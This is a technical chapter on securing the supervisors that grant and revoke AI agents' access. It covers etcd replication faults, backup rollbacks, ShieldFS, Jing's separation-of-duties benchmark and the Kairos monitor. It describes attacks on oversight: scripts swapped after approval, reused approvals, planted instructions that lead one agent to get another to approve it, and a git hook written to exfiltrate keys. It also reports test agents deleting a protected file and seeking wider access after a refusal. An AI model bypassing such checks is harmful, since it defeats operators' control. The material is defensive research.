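The Kubernetes project's guide, *Operating etcd clusters for Kubernetes*, treats access to etcd as equivalent to full administrator rights over the cluster. Anyone who can write to etcd directly can change the access rules without passing the API server's checks. By the membership test, etcd and everyone who holds a credential for it belong to the TCB.

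Kubernetes therefore recommends that, ideally, only the API servers have access to etcd. Operators can enforce this with firewall rules or with certificates, which also encrypt the traffic between etcd's members and their clients. Kubernetes does not plan to use etcd's own authentication, so anyone with a valid client certificate in effect has access to the whole store. Backups contain the same data, and Kubernetes advises operators to encrypt them.

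The guide also recommends running etcd on dedicated machines or in isolated environments for stability. If etcd runs short of disk or network capacity, it can lose its leader, and then nobody can change the cluster's state. The advice also matters for security if an agent's workload shares those resources, because an agent that overloads the disk could keep an operator from revoking its grant.

### From a revocation to its acknowledgement

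Suppose a supervisor keeps its grants in a three-member etcd cluster, and the operator revokes the coding agent's access to the package registry.

1. The request goes to the leader, the one member that proposes changes.
2. The leader adds the revocation to its write-ahead log, a file that lists every change in order, and sends it to the other two members.
3. Each member adds the revocation to its own log, forces the log to disk with `fsync` and confirms this to the leader.
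4. When a majority of members, counting the leader, have the revocation on disk, the leader applies it to its database and acknowledges it to the operator. The other members apply it to their databases as well.

The log is called "write-ahead" because each member writes a change to it before updating the database. A member that loses power can catch up by replaying the log when it restarts.

For n members, a majority is n/2 rounded down, plus one. etcd's FAQ lists how many failures each size of cluster can tolerate:

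| Members | Majority | Failures tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

Adding a fourth member to a three-member etcd cluster adds another machine that can fail but doesn't increase the number of failures the cluster can survive, so operators choose odd numbers of members. Kubernetes recommends five members in production.

A majority is enough because any two majorities of a cluster share at least one member. If the leader fails, the majority that elects its successor therefore includes a member with the revocation in its log. Under Raft, the protocol etcd uses, that member will not vote for a candidate whose log is behind its own.

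If so many members fail that etcd loses its majority, it stops accepting changes. Containers that are already running may continue. This is more suitable for a web shop than for an agent, because a supervisor that kept admitting requests under its last known rules would be honouring grants that nobody could revoke. The supervisor should refuse outside actions until etcd has a majority again.

A store with one member must write each change to disk before acknowledging it, or a crash can lose the change. In August 2022 a user found that a single-member etcd cluster could lose a write in a crash, according to etcd's robustness-testing documentation.

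### The fault in etcd 3.5

Replication assumes that every member turns the same log into the same database. *v3.5 data inconsistency postmortem* (Siarkowicz, 2022), a draft by one of etcd's maintainers, describes how this assumption failed.

Each etcd database stores a number, the consistent index, that marks the last log entry it has applied. etcd has to save the index and the entry's changes in one indivisible step. If it saves only the index, it will skip the entry after a restart, and if it saves only the changes, it will apply them twice.

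While simplifying the code for version 3.5.0, etcd's developers made every database save also write the index. But etcd raised the index in memory before applying the corresponding entry, and a periodic save could happen in between. The disk then briefly held the new index without the entry's changes.

Suppose log entry 501 revokes an agent's grant. All three members have the entry on disk, and the operator has received the acknowledgement. One member saves 501 as its last applied index, then crashes before it applies the revocation. After restarting, it resumes at entry 502 and never applies the revocation, so its database keeps listing the grant as valid. A supervisor that reads from this member will let the agent connect, even though replication succeeded.

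A crash at the wrong moment under heavy load triggered the fault. Most reports involved machines that ran out of memory, and the maintainers reproduced the fault by killing a member at random while stressing the cluster. Red Hat's *Openshift 4.9-4.10 Etcd 3.5.0-3.5.2 data inconsistency* also lists a full disk among the causes.

This fault was hard to detect. A single-member cluster has nothing to compare its database with, and etcd had no tool for checking the database against the log. Larger clusters could compare hashes of their members' databases, but this check was experimental and switched off by default, and Siarkowicz found that no users had enabled it. The check also passed if a member failed to supply its hash, a flaw that matters for any supervisor. It reliably detected this fault only when etcd started up just after a crash.

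Version 3.5.0 of etcd came out in June 2021. Users reported corrupted data three times from December 2021, and a maintainer confirmed the fault on 25 March 2022. Siarkowicz knew of no case in production. The maintainers reproduced the fault partly by luck. The etcd tests store data in a temporary folder, which is usually in memory, but on one maintainer's workstation it was on disk.

The repair took almost two weeks and several attempts. In the meantime, Siarkowicz posted a notice from the maintainers titled *Etcd v3.5.[0-2] is not recommended for production*. Version 3.5.3 contained the fix but did not repair databases that had already diverged. After updating, some of Red Hat's customers found that one member would not start because its data disagreed with that of its peers. This was safer than letting the member run, since it had probably been returning wrong data before the update.

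The maintainers then tested etcd's crash behaviour more thoroughly and found more faults. Wang (2022) reported two in November 2022, one of which could make members diverge if etcd crashed while compacting its database file. *Specifying a revision for a range request in a transaction* (2024), an etcd issue opened in October 2024, describes another way members could return different values for the same key.

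Replication protects policy state when machines fail independently. It does not help when every member runs the same faulty code, and it copies an administrator's mistaken deletion to all five disks. Operators need backups for those cases.

### A restore that brings back a grant

Suppose the supervisor's store makes a backup at 02:00. At 09:00 the operator learns that the registry token has leaked and revokes the agent's grant. Shortly before 10:00 a failed storage system destroys most of the members, and an administrator restores the backup. etcd numbers every change to its data, and these revision numbers show what happened:

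| Time | Event | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Backup, with the grant valid | 8,000 |
| 09:00 | The operator revokes the grant | 8,412 |
| 09:59 | Last change before the failure | 8,450 |
| 10:00 | The administrator restores the backup | 8,000 |

The grant is valid again. This is a rollback, in which an older version of the state that was once valid replaces the current one. Here it is an accident, but an attacker who controls the disk can cause one by crashing the supervisor and restoring last night's copy.

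Encryption does not reveal the rollback, because the backup decrypts with the right key. The checksum also matches, because the file has not changed since 02:00, and a signature would verify for the same reason. These checks establish that the state is genuine, but the supervisor must also verify that it is the latest, a property called freshness. Nothing inside the backup can prove freshness, because the backup was made before the missing change.

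A version counter kept outside the store can reveal that a restore has lost changes. If a separate service records that the store reached revision 8,450, a supervisor that finds it at revision 8,000 can detect the loss. But if the supervisor doesn't check immediately after the restore, 450 harmless changes will bring the store back to 8,450, and the numbers will match although the revocation is still missing. A commitment, such as a hash of the whole state, avoids this because the two versions of revision 8,450 have different hashes.

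etcd's own remedy for reused numbers could mislead a supervisor that relies on a counter. etcd's recovery documentation suggests adding a large number to the revision during a restore, so that revisions never decrease. One billion is enough for a week-old backup at up to 1,500 changes a second. A second option marks the older revisions as unavailable, which forces Kubernetes components to discard cached data from after the backup. These options make programs agree on the restored state, but they do not bring back the revocation. With a billion added, the restored store would also pass any test that only asks whether its revision is at least 8,450. The supervisor has to compare its state with the outside record before anyone raises the number.

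In the Kubernetes restore procedure, administrators stop every API server, restore every etcd member and only then restart the API servers. The project also recommends restarting other components that may hold stale data. This returns the cluster to a consistent state as of 02:00. Someone still has to identify and reapply any later changes, which requires a record of policy changes outside the store.

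### ShieldFS: registering each state of the disk

The preprint *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) presents ShieldFS, a filesystem that automates the outside record for cVMs whose disks an attacker may control. Programs use it like any other filesystem. The prototype adds about 2,500 lines of code to ZFS, an open-source filesystem that already has a write-ahead log and arranges its blocks in a tree of checksums.

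ShieldFS replaces the checksums with cryptographic hashes, so the root of the tree commits to everything in main storage. It also links the blocks of the write-ahead log in a hash chain. The root and the latest hash in the chain together identify one exact state of the disk. ShieldFS sends them to a registry, a service that runs on several cVMs and needs only 216 bytes for each filesystem.

When the supervisor saves a revocation and calls `fsync`, ShieldFS takes these steps:

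1. It writes the revocation to the log on disk.
2. It computes the new hash in the chain and sends it to the registry.
3. It waits for the registry's acknowledgement and then reports success to the supervisor.

ShieldFS writes each log block to disk before registering its hash, so it can recover from a crash between the two steps. Such a crash leaves a block on disk whose hash isn't in the registry. Recovery ignores this block, which is safe because the supervisor never received a confirmation and so never gave the operator one. If ShieldFS registered the hash first, a crash could leave the registry with the hash of a block that never reached the disk, and recovery would fail.

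ShieldFS registers each new root of main storage before writing it. The registry keeps the last two roots, so if a crash occurs between the two steps, the older root is still usable.

After a restart, the cVM uses attestation to show the registry which software it runs. ShieldFS then compares the root on disk with the registered one and recomputes the log's hash chain to its registered end. A disk from 02:00 fails these checks, so ShieldFS refuses to open it. The owner can still use a backup, but must knowingly accept the loss of recent changes.

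The registry also allows only one active session per filesystem, and a new session ends the old one. Otherwise, an attacker could start two supervisors from copies of the same disk, and a revocation sent to one would never reach the other.

Giantsidi and colleagues built a tool that alters the log on an unmounted disk and used it to run 63 attack scenarios against ShieldFS and 42 against plain ZFS. ShieldFS detected every attack, while ZFS missed those that also corrected the checksums, including some that dropped or reordered changes. The tool had earlier exposed a mistake in the ShieldFS prototype, which did not detect a rewrite of the log's first block. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, and their security analysis is an informal argument, not a machine-checked proof.

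### What freshness costs

Most of the cost falls on writes that have to wait for the registry:

| Workload | ShieldFS compared with plain ZFS |
|---|---|
| Buffered writes that do not wait for the disk | About the same |
| Database transactions (TPC-C benchmark) | About 5% slower |
| Mail server with frequent `fsync` calls | 1.7 times slower |
| 4 KB writes, each forced to disk without the cache | Up to 2.3 times slower |
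| 1 MB writes, each forced to disk | About the same |
| Reopening after a crash, with 2,500 log blocks | 1.80 seconds instead of 1.41 |

The researchers reported overhead below 10% for most workloads, but one test that overwrote keys at random in RocksDB, a key-value database, ran 1.68 times slower.

These comparisons come from ordinary virtual machines. In the cVMs that ShieldFS is meant for, forced writes were up to a further 2.5 times slower because their network connection to the registry was slower. Giantsidi and colleagues expect better network hardware for cVMs to reduce this difference.

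The delay is probably acceptable for a supervisor's policy state. In the ordinary virtual machines, the average forced write took 1.8 milliseconds instead of 1, a difference no operator revoking a grant would notice. The supervisor records used permits more often, but even writing them one at a time, it could save about 550 a second at that speed.

Data that has its own protection can stay on an ordinary filesystem. In another RocksDB test, the researchers put only the database's log on ShieldFS and the rest on ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. Durable writes were almost as fast as with everything on ShieldFS, and other operations were more than four times faster. This works only for programs that can check the rest of their data against the protected log. An audit ledger like Airlock's could do this because it can compare its local records with hashes stored in Azure.

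The registry is a new point of failure. Like etcd, it needs 2f + 1 nodes to tolerate f failures. If it becomes unavailable, programs can keep reading and making writes that do not need confirmation, but every forced write waits, and no machine can open the filesystem after a crash. A supervisor therefore cannot complete a revocation during the outage. The console should report the failure at once so the operator can cut off the agent another way.

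ShieldFS also trusts the software inside the cVM, so if an attacker takes over the supervisor and widens a rule, ShieldFS will register the new state like any other.

*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes keeping copies of the disk on other machines, so that after a rollback the system can both detect that the disk is old and restore the current data. The paper reports minimal overhead in most benchmarks. Giantsidi and colleagues object that each protected machine needs its own replicas, which take more computing power and storage than a registry entry. This objection matters less for policy state, which is usually small, than for a large database.

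### ShieldFS under Airlock

Arm's confidential computing hardware protects memory but not storage, so Airlock's basic design does not stop a malicious host from giving the supervisor an old copy of its disk. Abdollahi and colleagues leave this to additional storage protection and have built a first version of it with ShieldFS. Delignat-Lavaud is on both the Airlock and ShieldFS teams.

ShieldFS currently supports one protected storage pool per cVM, so the partitions of the supervisor and the agent were merged into a single pool, with a separate filesystem for each. The supervisor's cVM opens the pool at start-up and serves the agent's files from it. Azure Confidential Ledger, which already stores Airlock's audit entries, acts as the registry.

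On a development board, the protection slowed large reads from 112 to 14 MB a second. The researchers attribute this to the board's processor, which lacks hardware for encryption and hashing, and expect a much smaller slowdown on current processors.

Faster processors will not shorten the wait for the registry. Azure's median response time in the ledger tests was 213 milliseconds, about 300 times that of the registry that Giantsidi and colleagues built. If each forced write waits that long, a program that writes one record at a time can save fewer than five a second. That could be acceptable for revocations, but probably not for an agent working with a local database. The agent's files share a pool with the supervisor's, so writes to them are delayed too, even though it is mainly the supervisor that needs the protection. Separate pools would avoid this delay for the agent's files once ShieldFS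 supports them.

### What a supervisor needs after a restart

If a supervisor loses a grant from its state, the agent's next request fails and the operator can issue the grant again. A lost revocation is harder to notice, because the agent regains access and nobody receives an error.

| State | Effect of restarting from an older copy | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Revocations and narrowed rules | The agent regains access | Replicate, and check freshness |
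| Records of used permits and approvals | The agent can use them again | Replicate, and check freshness |
| New grants and widened rules | The agent loses access until the operator restores it | Replicate to avoid interruptions |
| Keys | The supervisor may accept a key that the operator has replaced | Replicate in encrypted form, in few places, and check freshness |
| Cached decisions, open connections, the list of running agents | The supervisor may act on outdated information | Discard and rebuild |

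An operator can also reduce the damage by giving grants short lifetimes. If the agent's grant from before 02:00 had expired after an hour, restoring the backup at 10:00 would not have made it valid again. Short lifetimes make the supervisor depend on its clock, which an attacker who controls the host may be able to influence.

The experience with etcd and ShieldFS suggests a sequence of checks for a restarted supervisor, all of them before it admits an agent's first request:

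1. Take over as the only active supervisor for this policy state, so that an older copy can no longer make decisions.
2. Compare both the version number and the hash of the stored state with a record outside the store.
3. Replay the write-ahead log to its registered end.
4. If the store has several members, compare their databases at the same revision. A member that does not answer has failed the comparison, unlike in etcd's original check.
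5. Discard cached decisions, and look for actions that the supervisor had permitted but for which it has no recorded outcome. It should not repeat these automatically, because the first attempt may have succeeded.

If the second, third or fourth check fails, the agents should stay in their sandboxes without outside access until a person decides what to do. That person may have to choose a backup and accept that some changes are missing. It is then safest to suspend every grant in the backup and reissue those still needed, although this interrupts agents whose grants nobody had revoked.

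An administrator who can restore backups but not edit rules can still change the policy by bringing back any grant that an old backup contains. Permission to restore the policy store therefore needs the same controls as permission to write to it.

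## A four-role architecture: who may change policy, approve actions and write the log

Even if a policy store survives every crash, one careless or dishonest person can still widen a rule in it. Separation of duties, a principle from accounting, addresses this risk by not allowing any single party to propose, approve, carry out and audit the same sensitive action. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applied the principle to agents that run commands and change files, and measured how well it worked.

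The work is a September 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, who designed the benchmark and ran every test on one Windows machine. The percentages therefore describe how one implementation handled attacks designed by its own author. The faults the tests exposed are probably more useful to other developers than the percentages, because similar mistakes are easy to make in any supervisor.

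### Four roles and one approval

Jing divides the work among four programs:

- The planner drafts the actions that the agent wants to take.
- The policy gate compares each action with a file of 17 rules and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. If the person does not answer in time, the gate denies the action.
- The executor carries out the actions that have approval, after checking the approval again.
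- The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent has no write access to the gate, the policy file, the log or the auditor. Jing assumes that the agent is the attacker and controls everything it submits, but cannot alter those four parts.

The agent can submit a command as text or as a structured request, which names an operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths. Structured requests are easier for the gate to check, because the same command can be written as text in many ways and the gate may not recognise them all.

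Suppose the coding agent has repaired the payment library and written a script to publish it to the company's package registry. Under the rules, a person must decide whether to allow the upload.

1. The planner submits a request that names the script.
2. The gate computes a digest, or hash, of the script's exact bytes and records it with its decision.
3. The operator reads the script and approves the upload.
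4. The executor computes the digest again and compares it with the recorded one. It also checks that the approval is unused.
5. The executor runs the script and records that the approval is used up.

The executor should write the step 5 record before it starts the script. If it crashes between the two, the operator only has to approve the upload again. If the script started first, a crash before the write would leave the approval looking unused after a restart, and the script could run twice.

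### The defects behind the two checks

Jing's first version computed a digest of the request but not of the script, so an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and have the executor run the new version. Jing tried seven variants of this attack on the working system, and two of them deleted a decoy file. After Jing added a check on the script's exact bytes, none of the seven ran.

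The benchmark contains 31 attacks on the approval process, including changes after approval, forged approvals and attempts to use an approval twice. The executor's check raised the number of attacks the system blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%).

An earlier version also blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. Jing points out that the defect was hard to see in the results because each decision looked ordinary on its own. It appeared only when a test reused an approval.

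A third defect made the system look safer than it was. A programming error caused two kinds of structured request to fail every time, and the gate turned each error into a denial. Failing closed was the right response, but it made a broken function look like a strict one. Jing found all the defects by running tests, not by reviewing the design.

*Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a chapter of a verification standard from the security foundation OWASP, requires the same two properties. Approvals must be single-use and cryptographically bound to the exact action, the requester and the context, and the approval screen must show the complete action. A digest proves that the script has not changed, but an operator who saw only the first ten lines may have approved harmful code further down.

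Lecture slides from UT Austin add an expiry time, 15 minutes in their example. Expiry limits how long a forgotten approval remains dangerous. The single-use rule is still needed, because an agent could repeat an upload many times in 15 minutes.

### A log that lost records without an attacker

Jing's programs append their decisions, executions and receipts to one log file. In the main benchmark, which ran one case at a time, every step left its record. Jing then let several programs write at once:

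| Simultaneous writers | Records lost at first | Records lost after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | None |
| 4 | 21.93% | None |
| 8 | 31.32% | None |

In the repaired version, a lock lets only one program write at a time, the program writes each record in a single operation, and `fsync` forces the record to disk. Jing repeated the test five times for each number of writers and lost nothing, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

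Besides leaving gaps in the audit trail, the losses could have made used approvals valid again, because the executor checks the same log to determine whether an approval is unused. The log therefore needs the same protection as policy state.

When several executors share the log, two of them could find the same approval unused before either records its use, even with a lock. A supervisor can prevent this by holding the lock from the check until the record is on disk.

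Twelve lines in the damaged logs were incomplete. The program that read the log skipped such lines without a warning, so nobody would learn that the log had gaps. Jing therefore recommends a separate check that counts the incomplete lines.

### Slow lookups and imperfect refusals

A supervisor that consults its log before acting also becomes slower as the log grows. Jing's program originally read the whole file for each lookup, and at 50,000 lines it took about 164 milliseconds to find a new approval. After Jing changed the program to read backwards from the end, the same search took 0.83 milliseconds.

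Old records remained slow to find. The time to find the oldest one fell from 676 to 228 milliseconds in a controlled test, but the worst lookups in a long mixed test became about 30% slower than before. Jing warns that an attacker could exploit slow lookups to delay the system. Jing estimates that the log of a deployment making a few hundred decisions a day reaches 50,000 lines within a month or two.

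A database-style index would address most of this problem, and Jing recommends either an index or splitting the log into segments. Expiring approvals would help too. If every approval lapses after 15 minutes, the executor only has to search the last 15 minutes of the log to see whether someone has used it.

Jing also broke parts of the system on purpose in 32 cases, for example by removing the policy file or making the log unwritable. The system failed closed in 28 of them (87.5%). Fatmi's perfect result covered only timeouts and an emergency stop.

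For a time, a change to the program stopped one of the test's deliberate faults from taking effect, and the measured rate fell to 81.2% even though the system was no less safe. Developers who test whether a supervisor fails closed therefore need to confirm that each fault occurs.

### What the rules and the sandbox each contributed

The benchmark has 313 cases. Jing compared configurations using 117 attacks that try to bypass the gate, leaving out five that could not have run on the machine. A further 54 cases are legitimate tasks.

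| Configuration | Attacks permitted, of 117 | Legitimate tasks denied, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution without checks | 115 (98.3%) | None |
| A gate that checks command text | 51 (43.6%) | None |
| The full policy layer | 36 (30.8%) | None |
| The full policy layer and an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The gate blocked the most attacks, but it still permitted almost a third of them with the full policy layer in place. Adding the sandbox stopped three-quarters of those. Jing therefore reports the two results separately, to avoid crediting the architecture with attacks that the operating system stopped.

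The 7.7% is a prediction from a model of the sandbox. Jing checked it by running 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Only 66 runs gave a usable result, and five of those 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because the model had predicted that five of the 94 would succeed, but these were all different from the five that did. Jing regards only one of the five as a genuine escape, an attack that deleted a decoy file outside the agent's workspace.

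A second experiment gives firmer evidence that the sandbox stops attacks. Jing ran 88 attacks with the sandbox on and again with it off. The sandbox stopped 45 attacks that succeeded without it, and no attack succeeded only when the sandbox was on.

During the first attempt at this experiment, two attacks reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. Jing's monitoring detected the change, and Jing restored the file. The accident shows that when the four roles share a machine with the agent, they rely heavily on the sandbox to keep the gate, the rules and the log out of the agent's reach. The sandbox therefore belongs to the TCB, even though it is not one of the four roles.

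All six wrongly denied tasks had the same cause. The policy let the agent write to its workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writes only in the current session's working directory, so the gate approved the tasks and the sandbox then refused them. An operator could prevent most of these wrongful denials by making the policy and the sandbox allow writes to the same locations.

When the gate referred an action to a person, Jing counted the action as permitted, on the cautious assumption that the agent might approve its own request. The table therefore measures the rules and the sandbox without a human approver. Under the same scoring, the final configuration permitted 23% of a separate group of openly dangerous operations. A person might have stopped some of those.

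This scoring is less fair to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, the three language models that Jing tested for comparison. Jing told them to require approval before any dangerous action and gave them no gate. They permitted between 89.8% and 100% of 59 attacks, but the scoring counted a model as having permitted an action even if it asked for confirmation as instructed. The models' inconsistency is a better argument against relying on instructions. Each model judged every case five times, and its five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

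### Extending the separation to people

The four roles are programs, but people still edit the 17 rules and can delete the log. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, called controls, that US federal agencies use, contains established rules for staff with this kind of access. The current edition dates from 2020, and an August 2025 update left the controls discussed here unchanged.

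The catalogue does not yet have a version for agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes versions for single agents and groups of agents, among other uses. Until these are finished, operators have to apply the general controls themselves.

Under control AC-5, on separation of duties, an organisation decides which duties must be split between different people and sets access rights to match. In particular, people who administer access rules should not also administer audit functions. That way, someone who can change the coding agent's rule from "the registry" to "any host" cannot erase the record of the change.

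AU-9 requires protection of audit records, log settings and logging tools, and an alert when the organisation detects tampering. NIST adds optional enhancements to it, and a further one to CM-5, the control on system changes:

| Control | What it requires | What it means for an agent supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9(2) | Store records on a physically different system or component | Taking over the supervisor does not give access to the stored log |
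| AU-9(4) | Let only some privileged users manage logging | A policy administrator cannot switch recording off |
| AU-9(5) | Require two people to move or delete records | No one can erase an incident alone |
| AU-9(6) | Give selected users read-only access | An auditor can investigate but not edit |
| AU-9(7) | Store records under a different operating system | One flaw does not expose both the supervisor and the log |
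| CM-5(4) | Require two qualified people for selected changes | No one can widen an agent's rule alone |

NIST's reason for AU-9(4) is that a privileged user who is being audited may stop the recording or alter the records, and this applies directly to supervisors. AU-9(3) adds cryptographic protection such as signed hashes, which help only if the attacker cannot access the signing key.

AU-5 requires an organisation to alert named staff within a set time when logging fails, then take whatever further steps it has chosen. NIST lists overwriting the oldest records and shutting the system down as equally acceptable steps. Microsoft's toolkit, which discards the oldest events, and Sharma and Shah's architecture, which refuses actions, could therefore both meet the basic control if they also alerted the named staff in time.

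The enhancements to AU-5 are stricter. One requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation unless another log can take over. Airlock's behaviour resembles the reduced mode, since new HTTPS connections stop during an Azure outage while file accesses continue. Another enhancement requires the system to delay or reject network traffic that exceeds the log's capacity, and a third requires it to warn staff before the storage is full. A supervisor with all three would rarely have to stop every agent or lose records.

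### Roles and rights

Combining Jing's roles for programs with NIST's controls for people gives a possible division of rights:

| Role | Read | Propose | Approve | Execute | Change policy | Delete records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and planner | Files and results for the task | Actions | No | Only inside the sandbox | No | No |
| Policy gate | Policy, requests and approvals | No | Actions that a rule allows outright | No | No | No |
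| Executor | Approvals and the files to run | No | No | Approved actions, once each | No | No |
| Human approver | The complete request | No | Actions that a rule refers to a person | No | No | No |
| Policy administrator | Policy and its history | Rule changes | A colleague's rule changes | No | Narrow a rule alone; widen one with a colleague | No |
| Log administrator | Log settings and storage | Deletion of old records | A colleague's deletions | No | No | Only with a colleague |
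| Auditor | All records and policy | No | No | No | No | No |

The gate and the executor can add records to the log but cannot change or remove them. The auditor in the last row may be a program like Jing's, a person or both. Jing's benchmark measured whether records existed, not whether an auditor would notice an attack in them.

The policy administrator may narrow access alone but needs a second person to widen it, because a delay in narrowing is riskier. If the registry token leaks at night, waiting for a second person leaves the agent with access. NIST makes a similar exception to the two-person rule for records when an immediate response is necessary for public or environmental safety. An administrator acting alone can still interrupt useful work, but a colleague can restore the access in the morning. Restoring a backup of the policy store counts as widening, so it needs a second person.

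This separation takes staff time, because the roles in the table require at least two policy administrators, two log administrators and an approver who is available when the agents work. A small company can combine some roles, for instance by letting an approver also audit other teams' agents. It should avoid letting one person both change policy and delete records, since that person could cause an incident and remove the evidence.

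### Agents that approve one another's requests

In an analysis cited by Jing, the company Kovrr objects that separation of duties works for people because they cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can approve theirs by routing them through one another. Suppose the coding agent may not publish packages alone, but the gate accepts an approval from a release agent. An attacker plants instructions in a bug report. The coding agent reads them and repeats them in its message to the release agent, which approves the upload. The log shows two identities, although one attacker directed both agents.

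Two agents may also fail together without exchanging messages, because text that misleads one is likely to mislead the other if they run on the same model. The agents at OpenAI in July 2026 organised themselves through a shared message board. An operator therefore cannot assume that separate agents act independently.

Jing leaves collusion between agents out of the study. The gate still addresses this concern because it is a fixed program that reaches the same decision whichever agent makes the request. The cautious scoring also counts every referral to an approver as permission, so the 7.7% figure already covers the case where approvers block nothing.

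To make approvals a stronger check, an operator has to ensure that the approver is independent of the requester. The operator can treat all agents that can exchange messages, or that act for the same user, as a single party. Alternatively, the operator can accept approvals only from a login that no agent can use, such as one that needs a physical security key. A second agent can still help by rejecting bad requests or by explaining a long script to the human approver, although its explanation may mislead.

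Human approvers are not fully reliable either. Jing notes that people can be persuaded and that an agent in an interactive session can ask them for wider access. In one unattended test, the agent asked for more access on its own initiative after a refusal. The system denied the request because nobody was available to approve it. Jing did not measure how often a person would have agreed.

### One administrator with every right

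Separate roles achieve little if one person can assign them all. An administrator who controls the accounts can create a second account and use it to approve changes made from the first. Whoever administers a machine that holds the gate, the policy and the log together, as Jing's does, can also bypass the roles by editing the files directly.

Replicating the policy store does not stop an administrator from changing policy alone, since the change reaches every copy. The two-person rule has to cover changes to the accounts, the machines and the rule itself, because an administrator who can switch the rule off alone can bypass it.

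The usual remedy is to put the pieces under different authorities. The team that runs the supervisor and the team that runs the log storage should not have administrator access to each other's systems. If both systems are in a cloud account with a single owner, that owner can control both, so the owner's credentials also need dual control, for example by giving one person the password and another the security key.

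AC-5 aims to reduce abuse by people acting alone, so two administrators who collude can still defeat it. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. Rotation does not address a more common failure, where the second person approves everything without looking. CM-5(4) therefore calls for two people able to judge whether the change is correct, and makes both accountable for it.

An operator who runs agents alone cannot separate duties in this way, but can still send records to an outside service that does not allow deletion. The operator can also delay any rule change that gives agents more permissions, with a notice sent to a second device. If an attacker stole the operator's login and made such a change, the operator would have time to cancel it.

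## Kairos and the Sovereign Assurance Boundary: fallible judges kept outside the trusted base

Most of the checks described so far look for exact matches, such as a destination against a list or a script against its digest. Other decisions depend on what the user wanted. A coding agent that follows a setup guide may install a hook, a script that the version-control program git runs before every commit. Writing that file may be routine or the first step of a theft, so a rule against all such writes would block ordinary work, and a rule allowing them would let the theft begin. People can judge these cases, but they are slow and their attention fades, so developers increasingly use a language model instead.

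A language model is a poor candidate for the TCB. Anderson required that a reference monitor be open to complete analysis, but nobody can analyse a language model completely, and the model may have to read an attacker's text to judge the action that text prompted. The classifier in Sharma and Shah's architecture raised the same problem. Two preprints from 2026 use model judges but limit the effects of a wrong judgement.

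### Release, refuse or defer

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) runs an unmodified agent in a microVM and puts a monitor on the host. The agent can reach outside the microVM only through its working directory, the network and the terminal where the user types the task. The monitor therefore sees the same file write or web request whether it came from a tool or from a script the agent wrote.

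For each write or request, which the researchers call an effect, the monitor applies the operator's policy:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. Otherwise, the monitor checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, came from a source the operator trusts, and whether the data may go to that destination.
3. If both checks succeed, the monitor releases the effect. If either fails, it defers the effect, holding it back while the agent carries on.

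A separate judge later decides what to do with the deferred effects. The judge can be a person or another policy engine, but in the tests it was a language model.

The monitor can't see inside the agent, so it traces values by matching them. An address counts as trusted if the same address, ignoring capitals and spaces, appeared in the user's task or a trusted source. An agent that deliberately disguises values can defeat this matching. Hempel and colleagues exclude such an agent from their claims about choosing the right effects, but not from three guarantees that they call confinement:

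- Every effect that leaves the sandbox passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

A mistaken judge can't break these guarantees, because they cover how effects leave the sandbox, not whether they should leave it. The judge can only answer "release" or "refuse" about effects the policy has deferred, and it can't overturn a refusal. If its answer is unreadable or the call to it fails, the monitor refuses the effect.

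Traffic to the company that runs the agent's language model is an exception. The monitor logs it but always lets it through, on the assumption that the company is not working with the attacker.

### One deferred file write

The preprint uses the git hook as its main example. An attacker has written the setup guide that the agent reads.

1. The agent writes the hook. The monitor can't trace its content to a trusted source and defers the write. The file goes into a separate layer on top of the working directory, and a write-ahead log keeps the earlier version of anything that changes. The real directory stays as it was.
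2. The agent sees the hook as installed and continues with its task.
3. The agent makes a commit, which runs the hook inside the microVM. The hook tries to send the user's private key to an outside server, and the monitor refuses the request.
4. The judge reviews the task, the policy, the guide and the record of events, and refuses the hook. The monitor discards the layer.
5. The monitor tells the agent what it withheld and instructs it to continue with the rest of the task.

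Nobody could have known at step 1 what the hook was for. Deferral gives the judge the evidence from step 3 while the operator can still discard the file.

The refusal in step 3 requires an explicit rule against sending keys out. Without one, a forbidden destination leads only to another deferral under the preprint's definition. The prototype can hold only one group of effects at a time, so the judge would then have to decide about the hook before the monitor could deal with the request.

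Deferral also has side effects for the agent. Its later file changes go into the same layer, so discarding the hook can discard useful work. When the agent doesn't need the reply to a request, such as one to send a message, the monitor returns a stand-in reply, and the agent may then make plans that assume the message has been sent when it hasn't. If the agent needs the reply, as when it fetches a page, the judge has to decide before the request leaves.

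### What the benchmarks measured

The researchers tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attacks that use planted instructions. GPT-4.1 served as both the agent and the judge. For comparison, they ran CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's task into a fixed program with rules about where data may flow.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
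|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos without the judge, refusing everything deferred | No measurable difference from Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |

On this benchmark, the judge doubled the number of ordinary tasks completed, with no measurable loss of security. The policy alone released 83% of effects in ordinary runs and 72% under attack.

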